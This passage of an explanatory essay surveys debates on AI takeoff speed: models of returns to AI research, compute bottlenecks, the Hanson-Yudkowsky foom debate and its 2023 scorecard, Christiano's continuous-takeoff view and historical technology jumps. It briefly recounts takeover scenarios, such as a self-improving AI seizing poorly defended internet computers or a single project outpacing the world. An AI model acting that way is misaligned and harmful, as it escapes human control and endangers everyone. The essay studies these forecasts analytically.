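Thorstad uses the same point against Box 4. Bostrom justified his falling recalcitrance by supposing that constant effort had doubled capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) plus software advances. If constant effort produces steady doubling, recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. But the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that the model wouldn't even produce exponential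 growth.

He is right about the effort, but his conclusion depends on whether progress is counted in doublings or in transistors. Under Moore's law, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those years, so by the end engineers were adding transistors roughly three million times as fast with eighteen times the effort. Recalcitrance therefore rose eighteenfold if measured as effort per doubling, but fell by a factor of more than 100,000 if measured as effort per transistor. That fall is fairly close to the 1/I curve that Bostrom assumed.

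So this objection depends on another of Thorstad's arguments, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If each doubling of hardware adds one point of intelligence, then recalcitrance rose eighteenfold and Thorstad is right about Box 4.

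But a linear gain in a test score can be a large gain on another measure. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. No one has found a natural unit of intelligence that would settle how large a gain is. For the feedback loop, the useful measure is how much more research a better system can do.

Thorstad's remaining objections are about bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and transistors are already approaching the size of atoms.

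Defenders mostly accept that growth must stop somewhere. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes the curve will reach infinity. A hyperbola could still describe the early part of an S-shaped curve well, and a limit that takes effect only after several orders of magnitude of growth is not reassuring. Bottlenecks are a better objection than physical limits because they can slow growth early, and the later models try to account for them.

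### Returns to research

Economists have since replaced Bostrom's equation with one that researchers can compare with data. Chan and colleagues use a version of it in which progress in software depends on research effort and on how much progress people have already made:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement each time.

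Progress slows down when a fixed number of people do the research. But suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

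Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so r = 1.25. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and all the doublings together take less than eight years. If β were 1.2 instead, each doubling would take 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth would take three and a half years. Whether progress explodes or slows down depends on whether r is above or below 1, but when r is close to 1 the two paths look similar for quite a while.

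Box 4 is an extreme case of this model. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1, which puts r exactly at 1. Bostrom's 1/I curve corresponds to β = 0, meaning that ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite. No one needs an assumption that strong to get acceleration, and Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder shows only that β is above zero. On the Moore's law figures, 21.5 doublings for an eighteenfold rise in effort gives an r of about 5. (That effort includes spending on equipment as well as people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.)

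The assumption that R is proportional to A is disputed. In the discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a critic objected that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two researchers, because a new researcher brings different training and ideas. The co-author replied with a thought experiment about copying Ava, a talented researcher at a top lab. Her copies would start out the same but could learn different things, while a company that kept hiring people would have to accept less and less talented ones. The critic agreed that a few copies would help but thought a large company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory", where everyone had the same blind spots.

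Efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a thousand mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant one has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology: it increases the research that each unit of computing power can do, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so extra work on the automated ones is a poor substitute for work on those that still need a person. Ord points out that the standard model describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming smarter.

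### Estimates of r

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues use that study's averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. After about 17 months, the pace would be ten times faster, so a year's progress at today's rate would take five weeks. The calculation leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers start work, as well as limits on computing power and data.

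The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, but the uncertainty about r is larger.

The estimates of r may be too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the years they cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger machines. Some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, also give large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. The estimates could instead be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill's measure of effort is also crude, since they counted people who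 published papers.

Estimates for other software are inconclusive. *Rebooting the Singularity* relied partly on a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and a reader found that the paper gave the lower end of one interval as 0.082 instead of 0.82. The co-author accepted the correction and attributed another discrepancy to a preference for the study's simpler estimates over those from its more complex statistical model. Such choices matter when the interval includes the threshold of 1.

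In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, which include chips as well as people. They assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The table shows the ratio under other published estimates of software progress, with inputs still tripling.

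| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.10 |

Researchers who disagree about how fast software has improved will therefore disagree about whether an explosion is possible, even if they share a model.

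Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and find that the loop needs each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. After a rise of 16 points, staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising, so the shortfall is evidence only about the loop's strength in 2026.

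### Chips and time

Even if r is above 1, AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company had a million times more researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait for chips to become available.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, or how easily one can replace the other. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could go ahead on a fixed stock of chips. In their second model, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and the elasticity is near zero,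 so extra labour would be of little use without more chips.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to be large. Better software doesn't automatically solve the problem in the second model, because it reduces the compute that experiments need but also leads to larger frontier systems, which the experiments have to keep up with. But researchers can already predict a good deal about big models from small ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say more data is needed.

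Bottlenecks can also stop a burst of progress partway. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two processes, each using half of its compute. If AI can improve only one of them, even reducing that process's compute to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. AI may also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work, since a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a business plan is good.

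In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord objects that this follows from assuming that progress depends on a power of A. If dA/dt were A × log(A) instead, growth would still be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it needs the power of A to be exactly 1. Ord concedes that growth between exponential and hyperbolic may look even less likely, but argues that it looks that way only to someone who has already assumed a power law.

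He also points to the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. The curve can't reach infinity unless this time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each round. Suppose every new system is ten times better than the last but takes three months to train. After a year, four rounds have produced a ten-thousandfold gain, which is enormous but spread over the year rather than concentrated in a single day.

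Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a takeoff lasting minutes to days would need either one gigantic leap or many rounds of improvement that don't require long training runs. Developers can improve an existing model after its initial training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. They calculate a takeoff of 17 months when they ignore training time, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

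## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about, and who predicted better?

Even a very fast takeoff would give nobody a decisive advantage if everyone went through it together. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, mainly debated whether one project could keep its gains to itself. They argued in blog posts in late 2008, six years before Bostrom's book, and again before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. MIRI collected the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is the debaters' word for a sudden leap in an AI's ability. Page numbers refer to this book.

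Early on, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10% (p. 26). Two weeks later, Yudkowsky called a fast, local rise in capability "likely", which sounds more like 60% than 10%, and gave a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (p. 235).

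The debate covered at least five questions, and someone could easily agree with Yudkowsky on some and Hanson on others.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| How fast? | Weeks or hours, though two years would be enough for his argument | A transition of several years to far faster economic growth |
| How local? | One AI leaves everyone else behind | Many firms and AIs share the gains |
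| What drives progress? | A few deep insights, then self-improvement | Many small innovations, accumulated knowledge and cheaper computing |
| How general is the winning design? | An AI that could do one hard human job could learn many others | Intelligence is a name for a vast range of separate abilities |
| What comes first, and when? | Hand-coded AI, in an unknown decade | Emulations of human brains, in two to six decades |

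### Both expected it to be fast

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average, but grows if it leads to 1.0006, and in the worst case its output can double in a tenth of a second. He thought self-improvement would also either fizzle out or explode, and that the exact balance needed for a gentle takeoff was unlikely. He thought a hardware overhang could set off the explosion, for example if a slowly improving AI took over poorly defended computers on the internet.

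Hanson found this unpersuasive. He replied that dozens of factors speed each other up in a real economy, and growth is usually still steady and exponential. Anyone who picks two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can get a curve that goes to infinity.

But Hanson did think growth had jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that each jump had made growth a hundred or more times faster. He thought this record was a reason to watch for another jump within a century. He guessed that after it the world economy would double every week to month, compared with roughly every sixteen years at the time. This would not be gradual in the ordinary sense, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

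Yudkowsky was less committed to a very short takeoff than his "weeks or hours" suggests. Near the end of the 2008 debate, he wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years (p. 403). Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. By this point they were arguing more about whether one project could go through a takeoff alone than about how long the takeoff would last.

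### One project or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff started from the AI research of 2008, when projects shared very little. Their designs differed so much that a programmer could not transfer what one system had learned to another. He thought this would be hard even between two AIs running the same code. If both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages (p. 278). Improvements to an AI's code would be hard to share for the same reason, so each project's gains would stay within that project and compound.

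Hanson thought the variety was just a sign of an immature technology. New technologies tend to begin in many incompatible styles and then converge on a few standards. Those standards let firms build on each other's work, and a developer who starts from scratch alone rarely beats a group that shares its work.

Hanson also argued that the first movers' advantage had shrunk with each of the three great jumps in growth. Humans displaced their nearest rivals completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over land and half by their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something by industrialising early, but it did not take over the world. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily. The argument is sensible, but it rests on only three cases, and the first supports Yudkowsky.

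Hanson's favourite example of a failed foom was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use his tools to build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of users. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He objected that a mouse does not redesign its user's brain, and he thought Engelbart had failed where the first human brains had succeeded because this feedback was missing.

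Yudkowsky also argued that even if Hanson was right and AIs traded improvements freely with each other, people could not install those improvements in their own brains, so the AIs as a group would leave them behind. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. Locality therefore affects whether there is a single winner, but a world with many winners could also go badly for people.

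The motion at the Jane Street debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger fraction of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. It was about locality and did not mention recursive self-improvement. Before the debate, 45 people supported Yudkowsky's side and 40 supported Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 supported Yudkowsky's and 33 supported Hanson's. Hanson had technically won, but the bigger change was that 20 fewer people supported either side.

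### Insight, content and computing power

In 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights would be enough to build a human-level mind, each about as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causation (pp. 444–445). His main evidence was that chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have nearly the same brain areas, yet cannot do science at all. A small change in design had apparently made an enormous difference. Hanson thought the difference came from culture. Once people had language, they could accumulate what earlier generations had learned, which chimpanzees couldn't do.

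Hanson called this accumulated material "content", as opposed to the "architecture" of a mind, and thought AI's power came from content. Against the opposite view, he calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world (p. 355). He later estimated that a takeover would require growth of over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week.

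Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it could build advanced nanotechnology (p. 400). That is about 7 to 20 doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough. They therefore disagreed partly about how much the AI had to improve. Hanson was measuring total capacity to do things, roughly like economic output, while Yudkowsky thought a much smaller gain in thinking would make the rest possible.

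They also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, though he called this a very rough estimate not based on real numbers (p. 257). Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when computing got cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously (p. 497).

On generality, Yudkowsky thought that nobody could automate a job like biology research in isolation, just as an economy couldn't make toasters without also being able to make light bulbs. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of details that no one fully understands. Yudkowsky said intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a function. The difference matters for locality because an inventor in a workshop can build a much better car but not a much better city.

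### The 2023 scorecard

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, is an attempt to score their predictions. Its author took every prediction from a single book, to avoid picking only flattering or embarrassing ones, and kept those on which the next fifteen years had provided strong evidence. For each one, the author judged whether events would have been more surprising to a reader who had believed Hanson or to one who had believed Yudkowsky. The table words each prediction so that agreeing with it means siding with Yudkowsky.

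| Prediction | Better forecast, according to the author |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI comes before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human content matters little compared with the right architecture | Unclear |
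| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Unclear, and Yudkowsky probably didn't predict it |

The author concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, with a reasonable range from "about the same" to "much better" for Hanson. Hanson's worst prediction was about Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand. In 2008 he thought serious AI projects might want to import its knowledge, but no leading AI system has needed it. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English words in Cyc with random symbols to see what the system still understood, and he expected it to understand almost nothing.

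Two of Hanson's three wins overlap. Sharing what AIs have learned and sharing improvements to their code both became easier because developers converged on neural networks and then largely on one design, the transformer. If these count as a single prediction, Hanson and Yudkowsky are tied at two clear wins each, and the verdict depends on how much weight computing power gets. The scorecard treats computing power as more important than Cyc, which seems right, because computing power has shaped the whole industry and most AI researchers could ignore Cyc.

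The scorecard also left out a bad prediction by each man. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture (p. 341). Modern language models began with something close to that, although their raw data was a large part of everything people had written, which is content in Hanson's sense. Yudkowsky listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, and the first was to buy an enormous computer and run the best neural networks on it (p. 346). He granted that two of the others, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work, but he did not say the same of neural networks.

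### Replies to the verdict

One commenter on the scorecard thought each man had been basically right on some questions where the other had been badly wrong. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson had an obvious advantage on massive capital investment, large projects that sell their output to the world, and the importance of computing power. The commenter thought most of the remaining questions could wait until AI had advanced further.

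This is fairer than naming a single winner, because it shows what each side got wrong. A small team with a brilliant idea did not build today's leading systems in a basement, but those systems also don't look like the patient accumulation of separate skills that Hanson admired in Cyc. Another commenter thought that Hanson's 2008 model implied deep learning couldn't work at all, and that the scorecard was too generous to him.

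Yudkowsky has claimed some of the credit for generality. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars without a special brain area for car design. He said the language model GPT-3 had turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had argued. The scorecard's author searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did predict broad ability, as the toaster example shows, but that is different from predicting a simple system. He has also written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate, conceding that his own forecast missed too.

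Some commenters disputed the verdict on computing power. One thought the paper that introduced the transformer would have helped researchers in 2008 more than a shipment of modern chips. But the transformer is useful mainly in big training runs, so the paper would have helped much less without the chips. Another pointed out that a decent language model can run on a laptop, which suggests that thinking takes little computing power once someone has found the right program. The reply was that these small models are much worse than the big ones and can't be trained on a laptop, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that could learn.

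Still, algorithms have mattered a good deal, as the yearly gains in software efficiency show, whereas Hanson expected new architectures to be "minor additions". Yudkowsky has said that recent results came from huge spending on computing, but he attributes this to the researchers' limits rather than to a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, but his forecast was wrong all the same, because he was predicting what those researchers would do.

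### Three grades that have changed by late 2026

The scorecard treated the race between AI and brain emulation as a small point for Yudkowsky, because both men had been very unsure about dates. It is now a large point, because AI has pulled far ahead and nobody is close to running a human brain on a computer. Hanson's date for emulations could still be right, since two to six decades from 2008 means 2028 to 2068. His mistake was to accept the view of older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades further off.

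Critics of the scorecard had a good argument in 2023 that AIs could not easily exchange what they had learned. Developers mostly trained each new model from scratch, and merging two language models directly worked only if they had started from the same partly trained network. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has since become an ordinary way to build models, and hobbyists were already doing it with GPT-4 in 2023. AI agents also pass text and code to each other when they work in teams. Yudkowsky was partly right that the insides of two different systems are hard to swap. But this matters less than he expected, because a competitor can copy a lot of ability without looking inside, and that strengthens Hanson's grade.

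The evidence on the importance of human content has moved the other way. Yudkowsky had claimed a win here in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in three days without seeing any human games. Hanson called this very small evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without content. Language models then seemed to prove him right, since they learned from human writing and, in 2023, mostly imitated it. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove, so they now do more than repeat human writing, though they still start by learning from it. The right grade is still "unclear," but the case for Yudkowsky is stronger than it was.

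### Why none of this settles the takeoff forecast

The graded predictions are about what AI would look like before superintelligence. They test each man's view of how intelligence works, which is only part of the reasoning behind his forecast. If progress needs huge amounts of computing power, a takeoff in a basement becomes much less likely, but a takeoff inside a company with hundreds of thousands of chips does not. Yudkowsky said during the debate years that he could not rule out a large agency running its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. Similarly, rivals can copy a model once it is on sale, but that doesn't help them much if its maker keeps it private for the few months that matter.

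AI passing human level without a sudden takeover by a single system would also be only weak evidence for Hanson. He put the chance of such a takeover at 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be 10%. On those figures, Hanson gave the outcome without a takeover a 99% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 90%, so it would favour Hanson by a factor of only 1.1. If "likely" meant a 60% chance of takeover, the factor would be about 2.5. A sudden takeover would favour Yudkowsky by at least ten to one.

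The best direct test is one Yudkowsky wrote himself in December 2008 (pp. 274–275), which the 2023 scorecard did not grade. He said that programmers could push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it contributed little to its own improvement, but that this seemed unlikely and would count against him "to some degree". Language models have mostly followed that path, and they use huge amounts of hardware, as he added that such an AI might already be doing. He also said his analysis did not allow programmers to keep pushing the same AI past the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat beyond any human, with it still improving smoothly and no intelligence explosion. That has not happened yet. AI's abilities are still uneven, and it now does part of the work of improving itself, so the period that would decide the question has arguably only just begun.

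## Why did later critics expect continuous progress?

In February 2018, Paul Christiano published "Takeoff speeds", an essay that made him the best-known advocate of gradual progress. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) traces some of its arguments to Hanson. Alexander adds that Christiano is a gradualist only by comparison, since he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

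### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would change the world almost as much, bringing nearly as much economic growth and military power. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed. For example, if economic growth rises from 3% a year to 3,000%, it will pass through 30% first.

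Critics expected somebody to build and use a less capable AI first because it would be profitable. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half as much would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the world without taking it over, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller but still large military advantage and used it to take whatever the company had. On this view, nobody makes the whole advance alone, because others have already made most of it in smaller steps.

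Christiano likewise argues that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will exist before one that is great at it. In an online debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that if AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, it will be about equal to the human contribution when it overtakes it, so progress at that moment can't be wildly faster than it was just before (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He estimated that AI would then take about a year to double its impact, and asked why AI should overtake people only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds.

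After that, growth could speed up a lot. Christiano talked about doubling times of 12 months, then 6, then 3. These add up to 21 months, and if the times kept halving, the total would never pass 24. Even without a sudden jump, progress could go from an ordinary pace to an unrecognisable one within two years.

### The output test

Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year. In 2021, he put the normal growth rate at 3% or 4%.

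The test measures how sharply growth accelerates. Suppose each doubling of output takes a fraction f of the time the last one took. Christiano's prediction then comes true if f is at least 1/4. If f is 1/2, doublings take four years, two years, one year and so on, and the four-year doubling ends two years before the first one-year doubling starts. If f is 1/10, a twenty-year doubling leads to a two-year one and then to one of about ten weeks. In the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, output grows by only 58%, so the prediction fails. Both curves are smooth, so a takeoff can fail Christiano's test without any discontinuity.

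The test is also a poor measure of what AI can do if people are slow to use it. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation would keep earlier systems from having much effect on output. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and approval takes most of the remaining time, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. Governments could already raise output a great deal by opening borders and letting people build houses, and they mostly don't. If he is right about this, AI could improve gradually for a decade and the output test would still classify the takeoff as fast.

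Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse. He said AI could help make factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and everything that goes into a data centre. He seems right about at least some countries, but it is unclear how much this would add to world output within four years.

There is also a practical problem, because Yudkowsky can win only when the world is about to end. Christiano offered to concede earlier, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound like Christiano's forecast coming true, as long as it wasn't just a rebound from a pandemic.

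### How "slow" came to mean a few years

Christiano called his scenario a "slow takeoff", but it is moderate on the scale in Bostrom's book, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Christiano expected a gap of years between AI that could produce 50% annual growth and AI that could produce 100%. In 2014, Bostrom thought a "fast or medium" takeoff was more likely than a slow one, so the two forecasts are compatible.

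Bostrom and Christiano also look at different periods. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI onward, whereas Christiano's test depends mostly on what happens before then, so the same takeoff can be fast by one definition and slow by the other.

| Time from human level to superintelligence | World output beforehand | Bostrom's label | Christiano's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | No boom | Fast | Fast |
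| Three days | Has already doubled in four years | Fast | Slow |
| Two years | No boom | Moderate | Fast |
| Two years | Has already doubled in four years | Moderate | Slow |

The second row describes a serious possibility. The online essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an interview in which Christiano said that people working on AI safety roughly agree that progress will probably have exploded by the time AI reaches human level. He thought they mainly disagreed about what happens before then, and that disagreement remains when differences in terminology are set aside.

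The word "slow" is also misleadingly reassuring. One of Christiano's headings was "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because in his scenario weaker AI has a large impact before superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky thought this was disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to come later from today's standpoint. Christiano meant that it would come earlier relative to superintelligence. Partly to avoid such confusion, many writers switched to "continuous" and "discontinuous". In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compares continuous progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden steps. He reports Tom Davidson's estimate that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would be significantly superhuman within another year.

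### Jumps in other technologies

Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version comes first is about technology in general, so we can test it against history. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, examines how often technologies have improved abruptly. Katja Grace was one of its main authors, and the group expanded it until 2020.

The researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each one they chose a measure, such as how much cotton a person could gin in a day, and collected historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

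The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been improving by 2 points a year. If a new invention scores 800, the technology has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so it is 95 years ahead of schedule. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a century, and robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly didn't belong to it.

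Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
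| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power for its weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
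| A copper-based ceramic, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on what is measured and which trend it is compared with. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was hyperbolic, as the data suggested. If AI progress is already accelerating, what looks like a jump may be a continuation of the existing trend.

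Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, but that such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in a trend. The 14% is more relevant to takeoff, since the issue is whether AI will cover the distance around human level in one jump, not whether it will jump next year. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Even so, Grace concluded that jumps were "more common than I thought".

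A century is also a strange threshold for this purpose, because a jump could be too small for AI Impacts to count and still big enough to put one project ahead of every rival. The study found no jump of even ten years in chess programs, although one program in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend. A four-year lead would be longer than four of the six Cold War lags that Bostrom collected.

Some of the patterns in the data favour Christiano. Features of a product that aren't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. Companies building AI will presumably aim for usefulness, and jumps in usefulness are harder to achieve because everyone is already trying to improve it.

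The Atlantic flight supports Yudkowsky's view better. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. AI could make a similar jump if it has to master every step of a job before it can do the job alone. Someone tracking the speed and range of planes could have predicted the 1919 jump, though not from transatlantic records alone.

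*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that most jumps happen either because very few people are working on the problem, as with powered flight before the Wright brothers, or because partial success is physically useless, as with a nuclear chain reaction. The first explanation hardly applies to AI if everyone expects it to be enormously valuable, so a case for a jump has to rely on the second.

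An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, called the specific arguments that AI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that base rates bear on the matter at all. In a further discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he pointed out that either some algorithm can do human-level science with little compute or none can, and the usual size of innovations can't change that. He is right about that, but the record of past innovations is still evidence about whether a crowded field would leave such an algorithm undiscovered until the last moment.

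### Sudden arrival and explosive aftermath

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for measured scepticism about AI risk in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018). In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel 2020), he found that the older arguments for a jump combined two different claims. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, will emerge suddenly. The second is that its abilities will then grow explosively.

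A sudden arrival of AGI and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. A lab might discover AGI unexpectedly and then spend twenty years making it slightly better. Or AI might automate research tasks one by one for years, with an explosion only after it had automated nearly all of them. Yudkowsky expected both a sudden arrival and an explosion, whereas Christiano expected a gradual arrival and then something close to an explosion.

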